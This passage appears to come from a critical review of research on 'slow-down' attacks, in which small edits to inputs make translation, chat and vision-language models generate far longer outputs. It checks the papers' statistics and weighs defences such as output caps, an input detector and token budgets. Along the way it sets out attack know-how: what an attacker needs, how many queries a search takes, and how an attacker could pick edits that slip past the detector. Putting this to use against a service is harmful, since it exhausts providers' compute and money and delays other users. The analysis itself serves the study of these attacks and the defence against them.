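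If the experiments used the formula as printed, the test was much stricter than intended wherever lengths vary by more than one token, and the success ratios understate the attack's success. If they used standard deviations instead, the ratios mean roughly what the papers claim, although output lengths may not be normally distributed.

At λ = 0 the test is too lenient, because an output of unchanged length counts as a success. This may be why some comparison methods scored above 50% on Helsinki-NLP at that setting.

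### Generation time and the two-part score

Making one slow sentence took 1.89 to 191 seconds on average, depending on the model, the kind of edit and the number of edits. For NMTSloth's three models, a single edit took 16 to 19 seconds on average. LLMEffiChecker's averages over nine models are slightly too low, because the calculation seems to treat the value of ε as a tenth model. For one white-box character edit, the nine times add up to 110.34 seconds, an average of 12.3, but the printed value is 11.13, which is (110.34 + 1) / 10. The other averages have the same error.

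Feng and colleagues also tested whether the second term of f, the probability of the chosen tokens, helps the attack. They removed it and repeated the white-box attack on all nine models with all three kinds of edit. The attack did better with the full score in 20 of the 27 comparisons. Without the second term, the increase in decoder calls from one token edit fell from 2,698% to 1,595% on Helsinki-NLP and from 369% to 109% on LaMini-GPT. But on AllenAI's model, the attack did better without it for all three kinds of edit.

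So the second term usually helps, sometimes a lot. But the test compares two versions of the gradient score, and doesn't show how well the search would do without any score.

### The missing control

Feng and colleagues conclude that the four comparison methods "could not effectively impact efficiency". This holds for the translation models but not for the decoder-only ones. SIT, one of the four, raised LaMini-GPT's CPU time by 867%, more than the 764% from LLMEffiChecker's black-box character edits. TransRepair, another of the four, raised CodeGen's CPU time by 287%.

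The comparison is also uneven, because LLMEffiChecker tries many edits and keeps the slowest, while the other methods don't select for length. Selection alone can find slow sentences, even without a gradient. If only one random insertion in a hundred sent a model to its cap, and the candidates behaved independently, a search through the 396 insertions for "understand" would find at least one of these 98% of the time.

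The black-box results suggest that much of the lengthening comes from selection. Black-box token edits put a random replacement at a chosen position, yet with one edit they lengthened outputs more than gradient-guided replacements did on AllenAI, T5, FairSeq and Flan-T5. Across all three kinds of edit, the black-box version did better in 15 of 27 comparisons. The gradient does seem to matter on LaMini-GPT, where white-box edits of every kind did much better than black-box ones.

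Neither study reports a comparison with random search, so their results don't show how much the gradient or the deletion step adds. The natural control would pick a token at random, try as many random edits as LLMEffiChecker does, and keep the edit that produces the longest output. If this worked nearly as well, the weakness would be easier to exploit, because an attacker would need only enough queries to the model.

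## What do the results show about deployed systems, and what defences work?

Chen and colleagues present NMTSloth as a software-testing tool, and Feng and colleagues present LLMEffiChecker the same way. A developer would run either tool before releasing a model, collect the sentences that slow the model down, and address the problem. White-box access is no obstacle here, since developers have their own model's parameters. The captioning paper makes this argument explicitly, while the two translation papers only imply it.

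Both translation papers also warn that attackers could use slow sentences to make a commercial service unresponsive. Assessing that threat requires evidence of how hard such sentences are to make and which ones the service will accept, rather than how often they occur in ordinary use, which is what a developer wants to know.

SynError, the comparison method that adds typing errors without searching for long outputs, gives a rough idea of how often slowdowns happen by accident. Its errors raised decoder calls by an average of 19% for Helsinki-NLP's model and by 3% or less for the other five translation models, but the worst case for Helsinki-NLP was an increase of 975%. An ordinary typing mistake can therefore occasionally slow a translation severely, so developers have some reason to look for such cases even if nobody is attacking.

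### What an attacker would need

If a service runs a public model, an attacker can download the same model and search on their own machine for sentences that slow it down. Finding one takes about as much time as it wastes. NMTSloth needed 11.4 seconds on average to make a one-character edit for Helsinki-NLP's model, and Hugging Face's servers took an extra 19.5 seconds to translate the edited German sentence from the first section. The attack is therefore useful mainly when the attacker can send the same sentence many times, and a service can defend against this by storing the translation and returning it without running the model again.

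If the model is private, the attacker has to test changes by querying the service. Searching for characters to insert can take more than 400 queries for one 20-token sentence, and hundreds of nearly identical requests from one user are easy to notice.

An attacker with a supply of slow sentences needs to send only a few to add substantial load. Suppose a service's normal outputs average 20 tokens and its cap is 512. One slow request then takes as many decoder calls as about 26 normal ones, so slow requests equal to 4% of normal traffic would double the number of calls. Neither translation paper tests this on a shared server. Both measure how long the slow request takes, but denial of service depends on how long other users have to wait.

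It's also unclear why an attacker would limit themselves to tiny edits. Anyone who wants a long answer from a chat model can ask for one. Small edits matter more if the service limits input length or charges for it, because they raise the provider's cost without raising the price. They also matter if the attacker is tampering with text that someone else will submit.

Security guidance has covered the general threat since 2023. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has an entry on "Model Denial of Service" (*LLM04*) that includes queries that consume a lot of resources, "perhaps because they use unusual orthography or sequences". This description fits a sentence with a stray letter in it. OWASP has since broadened the category into *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which also covers running up a victim's bill and copying a model through its API.

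OWASP (2026) kept the new name in the edition it published in August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the category rose from tenth place to sixth, and the entry now centres on attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The higher rank is weak evidence about attacks that use edited sentences, because the category also includes costs that attackers run up with stolen credentials. In addition, a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, and a collection of recorded incidents determines the rest.

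### The phone battery

Chen and colleagues ran T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, a phone with a 3,500 mAh battery. It processed a 29-word sentence 300 times, then an edited version 300 times. The original used less than 1% of the battery, and the edited version used 30%. This result is the basis for the claim in both translation papers' abstracts that slow inputs drain more than 30 times as much power.

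Translating the edited sentence once used about 0.1% of the battery. The owner wouldn't notice so small a drain, so an attacker would have to get the phone to translate hundreds of such sentences.

The thirtyfold difference is hard to reconcile with T5's listed cap of 200 tokens. For the output to become 30 times as long, the normal translation would have to be shorter than seven tokens, which is too few to translate 29 words. In the main experiments, the largest increase for any T5 sentence was to 19 times the normal number of decoder calls. With white-box character edits, the kind Chen and colleagues describe using on the phone, the largest increase was to about ten times the normal number.

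Energy per call may have risen as well. Translation software normally stores its intermediate results, so each decoder call processes only one new token. If the phone's software instead reprocessed the whole text at every call, total work would grow roughly with the square of the output length. A translation that went from 36 tokens to 200 would be 5.6 times as long and take about 31 times the work, which is close to the reported difference. This is a guess, as Chen and colleagues don't report the output lengths or describe the phone's software. It also fits only if the output reached 200 tokens, since the 115-token limit that T5's other results imply would give a factor of about ten.

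The battery readings could also be inaccurate. Phones often show a full charge for a while after the real level has begun to fall, so processing the original sentence may have used more than 1% of the battery.

A smaller problem is that Chen and colleagues say the edit inserts one character, but the printed version has both an extra bracket and a repeated "of". The study shows that a slow input can drain a battery noticeably faster, but it tested only one pair of sentences on one phone, so the factor of 30 shouldn't be applied to other phones or sentences.

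### GPT-3.5

Feng and colleagues also tried the black-box version of LLMEffiChecker on GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They took 500 seed inputs from HellaSwag, the sentence-completion dataset they had used for Flan-T5 and LaMini-GPT, and allowed one edit to each. OpenAI's API returned the number of output tokens and the response time.

| Method | Change in output tokens | Change in response time |
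|---|---|---|
| LLMEffiChecker, token edits | +176.92% | +156.53% |
| LLMEffiChecker, structure edits | +90.93% | +66.18% |
| LLMEffiChecker, character edits | +25.64% | +19.96% |
| SIT | +6.98% | +6.64% |
| SynError | −1.19% | −1.46% |
| TransRepair | −1.30% | −11.21% |

The GPT-3.5 result is the strongest evidence about a commercial system in either translation paper, and the effect is much smaller than on some of the small models. Black-box token edits lengthened GPT-3.5's outputs by a factor of less than three, compared with more than 13 for Flan-T5.

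Some of the increase may be luck. Chat models usually pick tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a short answer on one run and a long one on the next. Keeping the edit with the longest output therefore favours prompts that happened to get a long answer on that run. Feng and colleagues could have checked for this by running the chosen prompts again, and by comparing their answers with the longest of equally many answers to the unedited prompt, but they don't describe doing either. The 26% increase from character edits could plausibly disappear under such a check. The 177% increase from token edits is less likely to disappear completely, though a model may have good reason to write more when a prompt contains a random wrong word, for example to point out the mistake.

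Customers of OpenAI's API pay for output tokens, so an attacker who uses the API directly pays for the extra tokens the attack produces. A more likely victim is a company that offers a free product built on a paid model, which then pays for the extra tokens itself. OWASP calls this kind of attack "denial of wallet".

### Newer vision-language models

The images that NICGSlowDown makes for one model have little effect on others, so an attacker needs another method for a model whose parameters are secret. Wang and colleagues, including Simin Chen, developed VLMInferSlow for this case and presented it at the language-processing conference ACL 2025. It lengthened the text from four vision-language models by an average of 82.08% on images from the MS-COCO dataset and 76.98% on those from ImageNet-1k, with access only to the models' outputs.

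An attacker without the parameters can therefore make these models write a bit less than twice as much. Wang and colleagues also ran NICGSlowDown with full access to the models and judged it comparable to their own black-box method, so keeping the parameters secret gave the models little protection in their setup. But Gao and colleagues got 227-token captions from BLIP-2, so the size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the model and the settings.

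### Would a lower cap work?

The simplest defence is to lower the output cap. Chen and colleagues reject it because normal translations vary too much in length. Their evidence comes from MultiUN, a collection of translated United Nations documents. The table gives translation lengths for the five language pairs they report, and the ratio of each translation's length to its source sentence's length.

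| Languages | Sentence pairs | Median length | 90th percentile | Longest | Median ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 13.2 million | 24 | 52 | 97 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Chinese to English | 9.6 million | 41 | 87 | 179 | 1.83 | 8.26 |
| Chinese to Spanish | 9.8 million | 40 | 87 | 176 | 1.57 | 8.50 |
| Chinese to French | 9.7 million | 41 | 88 | 178 | 1.63 | 8.29 |
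| Chinese to Russian | 9.6 million | 42 | 90 | 180 | 2.25 | 13.75 |

The data that Chen and colleagues use to reject a lower cap on translation length supports one. They point out that a cap of 42 would cut off half of the Russian translations, but 42 is the median, and no sensible developer would put the cap there. A cap of 200 would cut off none of these 51.8 million translations, and most of the translation models in their survey had caps much higher than that.

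Lowering the output limit from 512 to 200 tokens would shorten the longest possible output by 61%. For Helsinki-NLP's model, whose normal translations averaged at most about 12.7 tokens, the largest possible average increase would fall from about 3,900% to about 1,500%. This is a big improvement from changing one number, but a slow sentence could still take nearly 16 times as many decoder calls as a normal one.

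A better cap for translation would depend on the length of the input. In the French-to-English data, no translation is more than three times as long as its source. With a cap of three output tokens per input token, a 20-token sentence could produce at most 60 tokens. Its normal translation would have about 22, so the attack could lengthen the output by at most 173%. The method works less well from Chinese to Russian, where the same rule would need a ratio of 13.75 and allow 275 tokens for a 20-token sentence. A fixed cap of 200 is stricter in that case, and a developer could apply whichever limit is lower.

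These calculations need a margin for error. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they measured length in words or tokens, and a long word can be several tokens. The largest French-to-English ratio is also a round number, which suggests that someone had already removed unusual pairs from the data. Neither translation paper tests a cap that depends on the input.

Feng and colleagues reuse the same translation data to reject low caps on output length for language models in general, but the data has little bearing on those models. A user can reasonably request one line of code or a whole program in ten words, so input length is a poor guide to how long the output should be.

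### The detector

Both translation papers also propose a detector meant to recognise slow inputs. It is a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points. For translation models, each point is the encoder's hidden representation of a sentence, and the groups are seed sentences and edited sentences. The encoder produces this representation anyway, so the detector can stop a suspicious sentence before the first decoder call, when the heavy computation begins.

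For each model and kind of edit, the researchers took 1,000 seed sentences and 1,000 edited ones, trained the SVM on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Most accuracies were above 97%. The lowest in NMTSloth was 87%, for structure edits on AllenAI's model, and the lowest in LLMEffiChecker was 83.65%, for character edits on Flan-T5. The detector added less than 1% to the time and energy used to process a normal sentence.

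Some of the accuracies are more precise than a single test on 400 sentences (20% of 2,000) allows. Chen and colleagues report 99.98% for character edits on Helsinki-NLP's model, though one mistake in 400 would give 99.75%. They may have averaged over many random splits, but they don't say so.

A more serious doubt is that the detector may recognise edited sentences rather than slow ones. Character edits raised AllenAI's decoder calls by only 35% to 103% on average, depending on the number of edits, so some of the edited sentences probably weren't very slow. The detector still classified all the test sentences correctly for that kind of edit. If it is detecting stray letters, it will also block people who make harmless typing mistakes. The 87% for structure edits fits this explanation, since those edits leave no spelling mistakes, but the low result for character edits on Flan-T5 does not.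 A test on sentences with typing errors that don't slow the model would settle the question, but neither paper reports one.

The evaluation also tested the detector only on the attacks it had trained on. An attacker who knows about the detector could choose, from their list of edited sentences, the one that slows the model most and still passes the detector. With white-box access to the detector, they could also use its gradient to steer the search. The high accuracies show that the detector can recognise these particular edits, which is much easier than stopping an attacker who is trying to evade it.

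Even against attackers who don't adapt, a high accuracy can be misleading because most requests are normal. If a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with a 2% error rate on both groups catches 98 attacks but also flags 198 of the 9,900 normal requests, so about two out of three flagged requests are normal. With a 13% error rate on both groups, which would match the 87% accuracy, it catches 87 attacks and flags 1,287 normal requests. If attacks are rarer, an even larger share of the flagged requests are normal.

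How much a false alarm harms a user depends on what the service does with flagged requests. The papers propose stopping them early. A gentler option is to let them run with a lower output cap, so that a user who made a typing mistake still gets a full translation unless it is unusually long.

### Time limits and token budgets

A service can limit the resources an attack uses without recognising the attack. OWASP recommends timeouts, throttling of resource-intensive requests, and quotas for each user. Some of its other advice would do little against these attacks. Limits on input size don't stop a one-letter edit, and hiding the model's token probabilities doesn't stop LLMEffiChecker's black-box mode, which needs only the length of the output.

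A five-second time limit would have stopped the edited German sentence, while the original would have finished well within it. But processing time depends on how busy the server is. A successful attack slows normal requests too, so a strict time limit would start to cut them off.

Unlike request limits, token budgets can separate ordinary users from attackers who force long outputs. Suppose a service allows each user 100 requests a minute, and normal outputs average 20 tokens. An ordinary user who makes all 100 requests receives about 2,000 tokens, while an attacker who reaches a cap of 512 every time receives 51,200. Both stay within the request limit, but a budget of 4,000 tokens a minute would give the ordinary user twice what they need and cut the attacker off during the eighth slow request. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry moves toward cost controls that count tokens and toward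 spending caps, because limits on the number of requests are no longer enough.

OWASP's recommendations don't come with measurements, and neither translation paper tests time limits or token budgets. Token budgets should still help, because they limit the number of tokens generated, which is what the attack increases, however the input was edited. Their main weakness is that an attacker with many accounts gets a new budget with each one.
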